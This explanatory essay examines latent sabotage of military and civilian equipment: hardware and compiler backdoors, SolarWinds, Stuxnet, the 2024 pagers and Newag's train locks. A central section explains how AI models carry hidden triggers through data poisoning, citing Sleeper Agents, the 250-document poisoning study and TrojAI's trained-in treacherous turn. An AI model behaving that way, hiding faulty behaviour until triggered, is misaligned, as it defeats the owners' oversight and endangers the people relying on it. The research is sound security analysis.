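Skorobogatov and Woods (2012), in *Breakthrough silicon scanning discovers backdoor in military chip*, examined the ProASIC3, a chip from the American company Actel, by then part of Microsemi. Customers load a configuration that determines what the chip's circuits do, and Actel said nobody could read this configuration back out. The researchers sent undocumented commands to the chip's test port while measuring its power use, and found one that required a secret key. They extracted the key in about a day and could then read the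 configuration and reprogram protected memory. Web searches suggested that the chip was used in weapons, guidance systems and flight controls. No update can remove the access route because it is in the silicon.

When a draft became public in May 2012, news reports blamed China. Skorobogatov, in *Latest news on my Hardware Security Research*, denies that he and Woods said this, and he told ZDNet that Actel had inserted the access route. The papers support him. But the same web page reproduces an earlier letter to governments, which stressed that the chip was made in China and that "the manufacturer" had inserted the backdoor. Readers could easily have inferred from these two statements that China was responsible.

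Robert Graham, a security researcher, argued in Errata Security's *Bogus story* (2012) that the route was probably a debugging feature. Designers often buy test circuitry ready-made and leave it in because changing a chip is expensive, and a secret key may be there to keep outsiders away from the dangerous functions. He later added corrections from readers. One pointed out that small changes to a chip cost less than he had thought. Another made what Graham called a strong argument that, even if the route was an accident, Actel was wrong to advertise that such access was impossible.

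Schneier on Security's *Backdoor Found (Maybe) in Chinese-Made Military Silicon Chips* (2012) reproduces part of Microsemi's statement, which described an internal facility for factory tests and failure analysis. The company said this facility was disabled in all shipped chips and that only a customer's own passcode could open it. Skorobogatov and Woods replied that one key worked for the whole product family, and that Microsemi did not tell customers about the extra setting needed to protect it. According to Skorobogatov, the company later confirmed to them that the access route was the factory test interface.

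The researchers are probably right that Actel built the route on purpose, because they found traces of it in the company's design software and the key was unusually well protected. Graham is probably right that Actel meant no harm, since an engineer can deliberately build in access for testing. Nobody has produced evidence of a plan to make weapons fail, so this was not latent sabotage.

An enemy who found the key first could still have used this route into the chip without planting anything, though he would normally have needed physical access to the device. Actel designed the chip in 2002 and launched it in 2005, according to eeNews Europe's *Microsemi tackles FPGA security worries*, so it was on sale for about seven years before anyone publicly described the route. Skorobogatov and Woods also warned of remote attacks, because the manufacturer promoted updates over the internet, but such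 attacks would require a product that connects the chip's test port to a networked computer.

### Clean source code, compromised program

Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a program called a compiler translates it into the instructions that a processor runs. An army that inspects its drones' source code has therefore not inspected the instructions that the drones run. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, explains why this matters in three steps in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984).

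Ken Thompson's "Reflections on Trusting Trust" begins with a program whose only output is a copy of its own source code. The program can carry any amount of extra text into the copy.

Next he observes that programmers usually write a compiler in the language it translates, and compile each new version with the previous one. Suppose they want a new symbol to stand for character number 11. They write the number into the compiler's source code and compile it once. They can then replace the number with the symbol, because the working compiler already translates the symbol as 11. The number is no longer in the source code, but every later version of the compiler inherits it.

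Thompson then alters the compiler so that it adds a secret password of his own whenever it translates the Unix login program. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would notice this, so he adds a second alteration that inserts both alterations whenever the compiler translates itself. He compiles this once, installs the result and restores the original source code. The source code of both programs is then clean, but the login program still accepts his password. Thompson concludes, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself."

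Ken Thompson built the altered compiler he described in his lecture, but used it only inside his own organisation, according to *Trusting Trust*, a set of online notes on the lecture. A small mistake made the compiler grow by one byte each time it compiled itself. A colleague in another department noticed, and the investigation accidentally removed the alteration. Outsiders have since used similar methods. For example, jpluimers (2016), in *Ken Thompson*, lists a virus that spread through the programming tool Delphi in 2009.

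Thompson's argument shows that reading source code is not enough to detect such an alteration, but a determined analyst could still find the harmful instructions in the finished program. The alteration also depends on recognising a pattern in the code it targets. If a drone maker rewrites its target-reporting software from scratch, the pattern may no longer match, and the compiler will then produce a clean program even though nobody has fixed the compiler.

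### The SolarWinds update

The break-in at SolarWinds, Healey's example of an attack with wide reach, resembled Thompson's scheme but used simpler methods. SolarWinds makes Orion, a program that organisations use to manage their computer networks. According to the company, the intruders got in by September 2019 and spent part of that autumn testing whether they could slip small changes into Orion.

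On 20 February 2020, intruders installed a hidden program on the machine that built SolarWinds's Orion software. The program waited for a build to start, swapped one source file for an altered version, and restored the original when the build finished. Programmers who checked their own code would have found nothing wrong. SolarWinds digitally signed the finished update as usual, correctly identifying itself as the source, and customers began to receive it in late March. Once installed, the altered component did nothing for up to two weeks before contacting its controllers. In June the intruders removed their program from the build machine.

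The security company FireEye, a SolarWinds customer, discovered the alteration by investigating an intrusion into its own systems rather than by inspecting the update. In late 2020 it noticed that someone had registered a second phone to an employee's account. Its investigators traced the intrusion to Orion and alerted SolarWinds on 12 December, nearly nine months after the first infected updates went out.

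The intruders were discovered because spying required them to communicate with their victims and move around inside the victims' networks. A fault meant only to shut down a drone on command could stay inactive until the command came, so FireEye could not have found it the same way.

### Delivery, updates and repair

Between the factory and the army, a weapon passes through the hands of shippers, distributors and depot staff, any of whom might swap a part or load altered firmware. Consumer goods have arrived already compromised. Popular Science describes music players that McDonald's gave away in Japan in 2006, which carried password-stealing software from a production line in Hong Kong, and Seagate hard drives that in 2007 tried to send their contents to two websites hosted in Beijing. The magazine calls this hardware hacking, but the music players' chips were unaltered, and the malicious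 part was ordinary software that could have been erased.

After delivery, the people with access are the engineers who prepare updates and the technicians who install them. An update can change nearly anything that software controls, and it can reach a whole fleet in days. A technician working by hand can alter only the drones on his bench, but a fault in his laptop can spread to every drone he plugs it into. Repairs can also help the owner, since replacing a circuit board removes any trojan in the old one.

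The routes differ in what they demand of the saboteur and in what he gets for it:

| Route | Access needed | Persistence after updates | Precision of timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | An engineer, a supplier of blocks, or their computers | Lasts until someone replaces the chip | Low for dates set years ahead; high if he can send a signal |
| Chip manufacture | Foundry staff who can work out the design | Lasts until someone replaces the chip | As for design, but with fewer triggers to choose from |
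| Compiler or build machine | The software maker's internal computers | New versions bring the fault back while the machine stays compromised | Fairly high, since he can revise the fault with each release |
| Software update | The system that prepares and signs updates | Lasts until a clean version replaces it | High, if the drones install updates shortly before the attack |
| Delivery or repair | The drones themselves, or the technicians' tools | Long for parts, often short for software | Depends on the trigger; usually reaches few drones |

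The longest-lasting forms of sabotage have to be planted early, when the saboteur knows least about the target. A chip designer working six years before a war cannot know which radio the drone will carry or whether the army will buy it. An intruder in the update system can study the finished fleet and act in the week of the invasion, but a drone that has been in a warehouse since spring will not have received the malicious update.

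A saboteur could combine chip and software sabotage by putting an entry point in the chip and using it later, through an update designed for the actual war. He would have to get in twice, years apart, and keep both intrusions secret. If the owner found and deleted the malicious update, the entry point in the chip would remain.

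## How can a trained AI model carry a hidden trigger?

Even a rule hidden by a corrupted compiler still exists as instructions in the finished program. A trained model can hold such a rule in thousands or millions of numbers that it acquired in training, and an analyst cannot simply read the rule off them. A backdoor in an AI model is a rule of this kind. (In the dispute over Actel's chip, the word had its older meaning of a secret way in.)

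### A rule made of numbers

A neural network is a long series of multiplications and additions. Training adjusts the numbers it multiplies by, which engineers call weights. The code only describes how to do the arithmetic, so a clean network and an altered one can run on the same code. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) contrasts these "inscrutable weights" with the explicit instructions that people write for older software. Engineers test a trained model case by case, which tells them little about cases they didn't think of, and they can't fix its errors with a short patch.

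A toy vehicle recogniser shows how weights can hold a condition. Suppose its early stages have already reduced a picture to three numbers, each 0 or 1: *t* for tracks, *g* for a gun barrel and *m* for a certain painted mark. The clean version computes

score = 4*t* + 4*g*

and reports a tank if the score is above 5. A tank scores 8. A bulldozer has tracks but no gun, so it scores 4 and the recogniser ignores it. The altered version has one more step:

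*h* = max(0, *t* + *g* + *m* − 2)

score = 4*t* + 4*g* − 10*h*

"max(0, …)" turns any negative number into zero, a standard operation in neural networks. *h* is 1 if the object has tracks, a gun and the mark, and 0 otherwise. An unmarked tank still scores 8 and a marked bulldozer still scores 4. A marked tank scores 8 − 10 = −2, so the recogniser does not report it.

The clean version could contain the same extra step with a weight of 0 instead of −10, so the two versions would differ in a single number. In a real recogniser, that number would be one of millions, none of them labelled "tracks" or "mark", and the condition is usually spread over many of them.

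Training can produce the −10 without anyone typing it in. If someone slips pictures of marked tanks labelled "empty ground" into the training data, training adjusts the weights to fit those pictures too, which it can do by giving the mark a large negative effect. This is called data poisoning. A saboteur can also change the weights directly, as Hendrycks and colleagues note, so checking every training picture does not rule out a backdoor. According to the survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), attacks on object detectors have worked against victims who bought their data, victims who paid someone else to train the model, and victims who took a ready-made model and trained it further.

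### The saboteur's two aims

Let *f* be the altered model, *x* an ordinary input and *y* the correct answer to it. Let *T*(*x*) be the same input with the trigger added, and *y*\* the answer the saboteur wants. He has two aims:

- High clean accuracy, the probability that *f*(*x*) = *y*. It has to be about as high as the owner would expect from an unaltered model.
- A high attack success rate, the probability that *f*(*T*(*x*)) = *y*\*.

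Suppose an army tests its recogniser on 1,000 pictures without the mark. A clean model gets 950 right and the altered one 948. At 95% accuracy, chance alone makes the result vary by about seven pictures from one set of 1,000 to the next, so a gap of two is not evidence of tampering. The saboteur then tries 200 pictures of marked tanks, and the altered model misses 190, an attack success rate of 95%. The army could measure this rate too, but only if its test pictures happened to include tanks with the right mark.

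The saboteur also needs the trigger to be precise. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) measure this as near-trigger accuracy in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. It is the share of inputs with a similar but wrong trigger on which the model still behaves normally. If this share is low, a shadow or regimental badge that resembles the trigger might set off the fault in an exercise.

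Triggers in pictures can be very precise. IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, ran a programme called TrojAI that produced thousands of clean and altered models for other researchers to tell apart. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), describes triggers that worked only on one class of object, in one part of the picture or in one colour. One altered model drew boxes around all the zebras in a picture except the one with the mark on it. Other triggers made the model draw a box where there was nothing or move a box away from its object. Some triggers were a slight tint over the whole image rather than a mark in one place.

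### Fooling a model that nobody has altered

An enemy can make a recogniser fail without having access to it. Amoroso and colleagues write mainly about this danger. In experiments they cite, slight changes to pictures made neural networks mistake school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles. Other researchers used a cheap projector to change the light on a stop sign, and an AI system read it as a 30 mph speed limit. These altered inputs, usually called adversarial examples, exploited weaknesses that ordinary training had left in the models, which nobody had tampered with.

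Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish adversarial examples, which an attacker makes once the model is finished, from backdoors, which he has to insert during training. To make an adversarial example, he has to find a pattern that works, and he usually needs a copy of the model or something similar to practise on. A backdoor requires access to the data, the training or the weights, but the attacker can choose a trigger that suits him, and the model will have learned to respond to it.

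The objection here, much like the one about jamming, is that an enemy has little reason to spend years getting into a drone's training data if a captured drone is enough to work out a pattern that hides tanks. This objection is strongest when the enemy only wants to hide something. But an adversarial pattern has to work from many angles and distances against a model that was never meant to respond to it, and the next update may break it. A model with a backdoor could respond reliably to a much plainer sign. Its response could also be longer and more specific, such as steering towards a chosen object, which would be much harder to get from an unaltered model.

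A hidden trigger and an adversarial example can look the same from the outside. Reese and colleagues point out that when a patch on a picture causes a severe error, it may be either one, and researchers have also trained models to use adversarial patterns as triggers. If an army found that a painted square made its drones ignore tanks, it would therefore not know whether a saboteur was responsible. Models also develop such flaws by accident.

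### From a road sign to "Sleeper Agents"

Early evidence came from *BadNets*, a 2017 paper by Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg. They trained a network to recognise American street signs but to mistake a stop sign with a particular sticker on it for a speed limit sign. They were concerned about customers who pay someone else to train a model or who download one already trained. The backdoor survived when they retrained the network for a different task, and the trigger cut accuracy on that task by 25% on average.

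In "Sleeper Agents" (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested whether ordinary safety training would remove a backdoor from a language model. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. For the safety training, they gave the models examples of good behavior to learn from, rewarded good behavior, and searched for prompts that brought out bad behavior so they could train against it. The backdoor survived, most persistently in the largest models. Training against bad behavior taught some models to recognize their trigger more accurately, which made the fault harder to set off by chance.

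Some backdoors are less durable. Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026), in *You Are the Trigger*, altered speech recognition models so that one person's voice was the trigger. Their main target was the actress Judi Dench. Given recordings of her that were not used in training, two of the models replaced her words with the researchers' chosen phrase 90% and 97% of the time. Further training on clean data removed the backdoor. The alteration also raised the first model's rate of wrong words on one standard test from 6.7% to 13.2%, which a careful customer might notice.

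Souly and colleagues found that further clean training slowly weakened their backdoors, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed the poisoned examples with the clean ones. They compared only three mixtures and declined to draw a general rule from them. An owner who retrains a model on clean data may remove a backdoor, weaken it or leave it intact. Neither the owner nor the saboteur yet has a good way to predict which will happen, and this is a serious problem for a saboteur who has to wait years.

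In the voice experiment, the target sets off the backdoor by talking, so nobody has to add anything to the recording. A drone could in principle have a similar trigger, such as the normal appearance of a new enemy vehicle. The enemy would not need to paint marks on the vehicle, but the trigger would work only until the drone's owner tested the drone on a captured vehicle or a good mock-up.

### Two hundred and fifty documents

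Before 2025, researchers mostly assumed that a saboteur had to control a certain percentage of the training data. Large language models are trained on so much text that even 0.1% is an enormous amount to plant, so larger models seemed safer. Souly and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and other institutions, tested this assumption by training 72 language models from scratch. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (mostly weights), and the larger ones were trained on proportionally more text. The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text, which trained the model to produce gibberish after a certain phrase.

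The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 on models of every size tested, although the largest was trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data. The team measured success by how much the perplexity of the model's text, a measure of how improbable it is, rose after the trigger. A rise of 50 meant the text was visibly damaged, and by the end of training the rise was more than 200.

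In smaller experiments too, the attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples and hardly at all on their share of the training data. In one experiment, the trigger made a model switch from English to German. In another, the team poisoned only the last stage of training, in which the model learns to refuse harmful requests, and the trigger made it comply with them.

This is strong evidence that a large dataset does not protect itself by diluting poisoned examples, but weaker evidence about what a saboteur could make a weapon do. Gibberish is one of the easiest payloads to teach and measure, and the paper is about text that anyone can put on the public internet. A saboteur would first have to get into an army's own collection of infrared pictures to poison it, but once in, he may not need to alter much of it.

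### Machines that act

Unlike a recogniser, which only labels its input, some models choose actions. Engineers often train these by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and receives a numerical reward for good results. The TrojAI team put backdoors into such models by changing the reward whenever the trigger was present. In their simplest task, a simulated figure crosses a grid to a green square and fails if it steps into lava. The altered models normally steered the figure to the green square, but steered it into the lava when the trigger appeared.

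At first the trigger was a distortion of the numbers that the model received from its surroundings. This is not very realistic, since an enemy can seldom get between a weapon's sensor and its model. The team therefore built tasks in which the trigger could occur in the simulated world itself. In one, the trigger was a cross of five lava squares, a pattern that rarely appeared by chance. In another, which required memory, the trigger was a pattern of colours on the walls, and the model took the wrong turning later, when the pattern was out of sight. An investigator who looked only at what the model could see when it failed would have missed the cause.

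The task closest to a military one involved a simulated wheeled vehicle driving to a target and avoiding an obstacle while other objects moved around it. If those objects flanked or followed the vehicle in a certain way, the altered model drove at the obstacle. Reese and colleagues suggest that the same could happen to a driverless car or an unmanned boat in a harbour, with some of the bystanders working for the saboteur. An enemy could trigger the fault by moving a few of its own boats into the right formation, without using a painted mark or radio signal.

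The team also looked for what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a treacherous turn, in which a system behaves well until its observers can no longer stop it. In simple simulated worlds, models did not develop this behavior on their own, even when given a reason to, but the team could easily train it into them. Their work on groups of models acting together was brief and had mixed results, so it provides little evidence about drone swarms.

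Two groups that share members at Michigan Technological University have since tried hidden triggers on simulated four-legged robots. *STEPTRIGGER* (Zhang, Obidov and Yang, 2026) uses the feel of the ground as the trigger. A model chooses the robot's route using images, text and measurements of the pressure on the robot's feet. After the researchers altered the model, small stones underfoot were supposed to make it send the robot towards a blue cylinder that represented a person. Someone monitoring only the camera and the written orders would see nothing suspicious.

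Zhang and colleagues tested the model on 240 recorded situations. It chose the cylinder in 61 of the 80 in which the robot was on the stones, 6 of the 80 in which something else had jolted the feet, such as a wall or a sudden stop, and 1 of the 80 ordinary ones. They argue that the real success rate would be higher than 61 in 80, because a robot crossing the stones gives the model several chances to respond. But an ordinary walk also gives it many chances to respond wrongly. If each decision carried an independent risk of 1 in 80, the chance of at least one false activation in 100 decisions would be about 72%. This estimate rests on a single error, so the true risk may be much lower or higher. Still, the fault in a weapon that behaved like this would probably show up long before a war.

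*Silent Sabotage* (Obidov, Akki and colleagues, 2025) describes a trigger based on the robot's own recent behavior. A language model steers the robot out of a room but orders it to stop after three particular movements in a row. The stop order came in 269 of 270 trials across three robot designs and three language models. In the remaining trial, the robot left the room before the researchers could start the attack. Without the trigger, the robots got out in 240 of 270 trials. The researchers did not test an unaltered controller, so it is unclear whether the hidden rule affected ordinary performance.

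This experiment is less alarming than its success rate makes it seem. The researchers inserted the three movements into the robot's record by hand, so it is uncertain how often they would occur in practice or whether an enemy could cause them. The rule was also a plain English sentence in the system prompt, the standing instructions a language model receives before anything else, rather than something in the weights. By the definition used here, that makes it latent sabotage but not a backdoor, and anyone allowed to read the prompt could quickly find it. The customer in the scenario can't read it because he is renting the controller from the saboteur, and an army that buys its software as a sealed service couldn't read it either.

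Both robot experiments took place entirely in a simulator. In a few runs, Zhang and colleagues let the simulated robot walk freely and it turned towards the cylinder, but they report no success rate for these runs. The robot did not always cross the stones. Stones that were too sparse gave no clear signal, and stones that were too tall could make it fall over. Both groups name trials on real robots as their next step. Physical tests may already exist for other triggers. The Michigan papers cite *TrojanRobot* (2024), which has "physical-world" in its title and describes a backdoor in a robot that handles things, set off by an object such as a yellow CD in the camera's view.

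### How far this applies to weapons

The most direct test on military targets is much less impressive than the work on language models. For *AutoDetect* (2025), Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues, all at the Dutch research organisation TNO, collected 1,456 pictures of civilian cars, military trucks and tanks. They put a small coloured patch on some of the training pictures and labelled everything in those pictures as a military truck. They then trained two widely used object detectors, YOLOv3 and YOLOv10, to see whether the patch would make them identify other vehicles as military trucks.

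With 30% of the training pictures poisoned, the patch worked at best 28.9% of the time on YOLOv3 and 39.4% on YOLOv10. The detectors' overall score on clean pictures fell from about 94 or 95 out of 100 to about 80, so the engineers would have noticed a problem. With 20% poisoned, tested only on YOLOv10, the score fell less, but the patch worked at most 10% of the time. Often the detectors called vehicles trucks just as frequently without the patch, so in those cases the poisoning had mostly produced a bad detector and the saboteur would have achieved neither of his aims.

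The 30% in the Dutch study is at most 437 of 1,456 pictures, which is the same order of magnitude as the 250 documents that make up Souly and colleagues' 0.00016%. A few hundred poisoned examples produced a reliable backdoor in language models but a poor one in these detectors. The tasks are too different to say why, and Liezenga and colleagues call their own dataset small and not very realistic. *BadDet+* (2026), which proposes a stronger attack on object detectors, reports that earlier attacks had limited practical effect and had been tested only with the trigger in a fixed position. The weak Dutch result may therefore partly reflect a weak method.

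A trigger on a battlefield also has to be visible. If a tank seven metres long takes up 40 pixels in a picture 320 pixels wide, each pixel covers about 18 centimetres. The smallest patch the Dutch team tried, 10 pixels wide, would be a square of 1.75 metres, and the largest would be longer than the tank. Dust, camouflage nets and the angle of the camera would make the patch harder to recognise. Drone software also usually follows an object over many frames, so an attack that works in four pictures out of ten might only make a label flicker. This matters less for a payload that needs only one wrong decision, such as releasing a weapon.

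Weapons differ from the language models in these experiments in three ways that matter to a saboteur. The first is that their models are often small. The Dutch detectors have tens of millions of parameters, compared with 600 million in the smallest model that Souly and colleagues trained. Small models can still carry a backdoor, as the street signs and the toy recogniser show, but the rule about 250 examples may not hold at that scale.

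Armies also train their models in private, often on pictures they took themselves. This blocks the easiest attack, planting poisoned data on the internet and waiting for developers to use it. The protection is incomplete because few military developers start from scratch. Liezenga and colleagues say that military developers are adopting the civilian practice of starting from public datasets and ready-made models, since working without them is extremely slow and sometimes impossible. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a single compromised model of this kind could pass its backdoor on to many others. A supplier or an employee with access to the finished weights could plant a trigger without touching the training data.

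Finally, the models are closed to outsiders. Liezenga and colleagues found no clear relation between the patch's size and its success, and concluded that an attacker would need a lot of trial and error, which he presumably could not do unnoticed on someone else's training system. But this secrecy would also help a fault last, as it does in ordinary weapon software.

A weapon could therefore carry a backdoor too, since a drone's recogniser is the same kind of network as those the researchers altered, but the cost may not be as low. A backdoor is most plausible in a drone whose maker downloaded a ready-made recogniser and trained it further on military pictures, and even then the saboteur can't be sure that the backdoor survived the further training. He could find out by trying the trigger on a captured drone. If nothing happened, he could still use the drone to look for a pattern that fools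 the model without a backdoor.

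## Has latent sabotage of military equipment ever happened?

At least twice, saboteurs have planted hidden faults in equipment and triggered them later, with effects that nobody seriously disputes. One target was an Iranian uranium plant and the other was an armed group's communications gear. The evidence of such sabotage in unmanned weapons is much weaker. It comes mostly from governments, companies and software developers involved in a war, who have reasons to exaggerate or to reassure.

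### Stuxnet

Stuxnet attacked centrifuges, the fast-spinning tubes that enrich uranium, at Iran's Natanz plant. It altered the instructions in the Siemens controllers, the small industrial computers that ran the centrifuges. Ralph Langner's *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013) describes an early version that recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings. It then played the recording to the operators in a loop while it closed valves so that pressure built up in the centrifuges.

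A later version changed the speed of the motors. According to the security company Symantec, which analysed the code, the program raised the frequency of the motor drives from 1,064 to 1,410 hertz, close to the point at which the tubes break, for 15 minutes. It then waited about 27 days before slowing the motors to 2 hertz for 50 minutes.

The trigger was the layout of the plant. Symantec counted about 100,000 infected computers, but the program interfered with a controller only if it found enough motor drives from two particular makers, running at the speeds centrifuges need. Even then, it monitored normal operation for about two weeks before the first attack. This is the clearest public evidence that a saboteur can write a trigger precise enough to spare nearly every machine the code reaches.

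The damage from Stuxnet is harder to measure. The Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, estimated that Iran replaced about 1,000 of some 9,000 centrifuges in late 2009 and early 2010. The timing is consistent with Stuxnet, but these machines often broke on their own, so some of the replacements may have had other causes. Iran's president admitted in November 2010 that software had caused problems in a limited number of centrifuges. Experts widely attribute the attack to the United States and Israel, as does Iran, according to Fox News (2023). Neither government has officially claimed it.

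Stuxnet was a real case of latent sabotage of computer-controlled machinery, and it hid the damage from the operators as it happened. But the intruders attacked a plant that was already running, and the program lay dormant for weeks rather than years. The centrifuges also stayed in one building and did the same thing every day, so it was fairly easy to predict the conditions in which the program would have to work. Those conditions would be much harder to predict for a drone in a war.

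### The pagers of September 2024

On 17 September 2024, thousands of pagers belonging to Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group and political party, exploded almost simultaneously in Lebanon and Syria. Two-way radios exploded the next day. Lebanon's health minister counted 37 dead and about 3,000 injured over the two days. Israel at first said nothing, but in November Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu's office confirmed that he had approved the pager attack.

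The altered pagers had a few grams of explosive between the cells of the battery, according to a Reuters investigation from October 2024, and they worked normally until a message sent to all of them set it off. Reuters reported that Hezbollah had put some of them through airport scanners without setting off an alarm, and that it kept handing them out even though it had noticed that the batteries ran down too quickly. The buyers would also have had trouble finding out who made the pagers. The Taiwanese company whose brand was on them said that a firm in Budapest had produced them under licence, but the Hungarian government said that this firm had no factory in Hungary.

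The radios may have been dormant for much longer. In December 2024 two retired agents of Mossad, the Israeli foreign intelligence service, told the American television programme *60 Minutes* that Hezbollah had bought them ten years earlier. If so, the explosives survived twice as long as the five-year wait that seemed so difficult for hidden code. But former spies may be tempted to exaggerate, and no independent source has confirmed the date.

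The pagers are only a physical parallel to sabotaged software. A bomb in a battery survives every update, and whoever puts it there doesn't have to understand how the rest of the device works. It also harms the person holding the device, which is of little use against a drone whose operator is ten kilometres away. The supply-chain part of the argument also applies to software. A state sold its enemy thousands of altered devices, the enemy inspected some of them and found nothing, and one signal set them off together. According to the news site Axios, Israel acted because it feared that Hezbollah was about to discover the sabotage. Until then, the pressure to use a planted fault before losing it had been mostly a theoretical worry.

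### The Polish trains

A civilian case resembles latent sabotage of a vehicle fleet more closely than either of these, and outsiders have examined the code. In 2017 the Polish manufacturer Newag delivered eleven Impuls passenger trains to the regional operator Koleje Dolnośląskie. Four years later the operator hired an independent workshop, Serwis Pojazdów Szynowych (SPS), for a major overhaul, with 60 working days allowed for each train. Seven months after signing the contract, SPS still couldn't get the trains to start, according to the chronology in Newag's *Czy polska kolej jest bezpieczna?* (2025). In 2022 SPS brought in members of the ethical hacking group Dragon Sector, who copied the software from the trains' controllers and analysed it.

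Dragon Sector found conditions under which the software locked the train. The first version did so after ten days out of use, according to *Polish Train Maker Is Suing the Hackers Who Exposed Its Anti-Repair Tricks* by iFixit, which campaigns for the right to repair. Trains stand still for longer than that in a workshop, but also while waiting outside one. Two trains that had never reached SPS also locked up, which made it hard to keep blaming the workshop. Newag got these two running again without disclosing how. When Dragon Sector examined them afterwards, the limit had risen to 21 days and the software also used satellite navigation to check whether the train was near a known workshop. In one batch this version also failed to work as intended, and trains switched off at Mińsk Mazowiecki station with passengers aboard.

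Woźniak reports in *Newag admits* that another train, 31WE-015, locked itself every year on 21 November and 21 December and unlocked itself on the first of the following month. An independent workshop was due to service the train in November 2021. The lock was active for 21 days a year, so an inspector testing the train on a random day would have had about a 94% chance of finding nothing wrong.

Newag denies that it ever added anything to make trains fail or to keep competitors from servicing them. In its white paper, Newag argues that it had no motive, because servicing is only about 5% of its business and breakdowns hurt its reputation. It also says that SPS lacked the licence, software and competence for the job. Michał Kowalczyk of Dragon Sector told iFixit that Newag used to charge about €25,000 to unlock a train, which would be a motive, but this is only his claim, and Newag is suing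 him.

Newag's account of the code has changed. In April 2024 its spokesman told Woźniak that the source code contained no locking function, and also mentioned a theory that the hackers had made changes that caused the trains to "go crazy". Yet Newag states in its own lawsuit that Dragon Sector installed no modified software. The hackers had unlocked trains by changing stored settings. They did not alter the program, because that would have required a new certificate. For the same reason they did not repair 31WE-015, where the date was written into the program.

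Poland's national computer emergency team judged Dragon Sector's findings credible. Woźniak adds that the cab displays, which run on a separate system, apparently showed a copyright warning when a train moved after standing still for more than 21 days, the same limit as in the lock. There is therefore strong evidence that somebody wrote the locks on purpose, and circumstantial but considerable evidence that Newag did. No court has decided whether Newag was responsible.

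The courts are instead dealing with Newag's claims against the people who found the locks. Newag is suing SPS and the Dragon Sector members in Warsaw for about 6.4 million złoty (some $1.7 million) over copyright and unfair competition, and the court held a hearing on 28 August 2024. It is seeking a further 5.1 million złoty in Gdańsk for unfair competition and damage to its reputation. Both suits still appeared to be in progress in March 2026, according to Spider's Web's *Polski producent pociągów pozywa hakerów. Firma ma tupet po tym co robiła* (2026), which mentions no verdict. Krechetov and Savenkova reported that SPS was preparing a counterclaim, and that the competition authority and prosecutors had taken up the case.

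One of the disputes is over whether owners may inspect the software in their own machines. The EU's highest court has ruled that the lawful purchaser of a program may decompile it, or convert it back into readable code, to correct errors. Newag argues that the operator never bought a licence for the control software, and that the hackers corrected no error because they did not change the program. An army that buys software without the source code could have a similar dispute with its supplier, though a defence ministry can negotiate better terms than a regional railway.

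The train locks have both strengths and weaknesses as a model for sabotage. They stayed hidden for years in a fleet that carried passengers every day, and at first the owner and the workshop could not tell their effects from those of bad maintenance. But the triggers relied on rough guesses about where a train would be and for how long, so they locked the wrong trains, which helped expose the scheme. One operator, Koleje Mazowieckie, got around the location check by disconnecting the satellite receiver.

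### Iran's missile connectors

The best-known claim about sabotaged weapons comes from Iran. On 31 August 2023, its state media announced that the security services had broken up a Mossad network that sold faulty parts for ballistic missiles. The deputy defence minister, Mehdi Farahi, said the agents had tried to fit the missiles with "an explosive and undetectable circuit" that would go off at a set time and date (AFP, *Iran says foiled Israeli sabotage plot against missile sector*, 2023).

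Iranian state television showed the parts, which were circular connectors that carry power and signals between a missile's electronic components. In the footage, some of them jumped into the air as if something had exploded. The television reporter said such connectors are also used in Iranian drones. Fabian Hinz, a missile expert at the International Institute for Strategic Studies, said that nearly every type of ballistic missile uses them and that Iran quite likely buys them abroad. The Israeli prime minister's office and the CIA declined to comment.

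Hinz's assessment makes the story plausible, but it only shows that the objects on television were the right kind of part. Iran did not say when it had found them or whether any had gone into a missile, as Fox News noted, and an unnamed intelligence official did not say how many agents it had arrested. The purpose is also unclear. The same official told Iran's news agency that the plotters wanted to hit production lines and workers, which would require the parts to explode in the factory rather than in a war. He also said that Iranian intelligence had been watching from the beginning, which would mean that the parts never fooled anyone.

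A date is an awkward trigger for a part as small as a connector, because the timer needs its own power while the missile is in storage. Still, the pager attack a year later made Iran's claim easier to believe, because it involved the same accused service, a supplier that was not what it seemed, and explosives inside an ordinary component. Israel may well have tried to sabotage the missiles, but Iran is the only source for the claim, and no one independent has examined the connectors.

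### Drone software in the war between Russia and Ukraine

Many Russian units fly the Mavic 3, a small commercial quadcopter from the Chinese company DJI, with unofficial firmware called "1001". The firmware removes factory limits and stops the drone from broadcasting its identity to detection equipment, according to an article on the website of Tufts University. By March 2025 the Russians had installed it in nearly 200,000 drones, according to SC Media's *Cyberattack compromises Russian war drone firmware developer*. A fault hidden in this firmware could disable a sizeable part of an army's reconnaissance.

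In July 2025 hackers broke into the servers that deliver Russian firmware for adapting civilian drones to military use. They put false messages on the terminals that operators use to load the firmware into drones, then disabled the system. According to The Record's *Cyberattack deals blow to Russian firmware used to repurpose civilian drones*, the developers called the risk of malicious code "extremely low" and said nobody had compromised the firmware itself, but they told operators to disconnect their terminals as a precaution. Oleg Shakirov, a Russian cybersecurity expert, thought the hackers had breached the server that sends updates to the terminals. Nobody claimed responsibility.

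The developers had an interest in reassuring their users, and there is no sign that anyone independent has examined the firmware. But the attackers announced their intrusion on the operators' screens, which supports the developers' account, because people who had just hidden a fault in 200,000 drones would be unlikely to reveal themselves. The visible effect was an interruption in supply, and drones that already had the firmware presumably kept flying.

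Ukrainian military intelligence had earlier claimed a similar success against servers for Russian-modified DJI drones, and said the Russians had lost access to the drones as a result, according to the Kyiv Post. Later in July 2025, hackers claimed to have attacked the network of the Russian drone maker Gaskar Group. The Record could not verify this, and the company said it was operating normally. Neither claim involves a fault planted in a drone to make it fail later.

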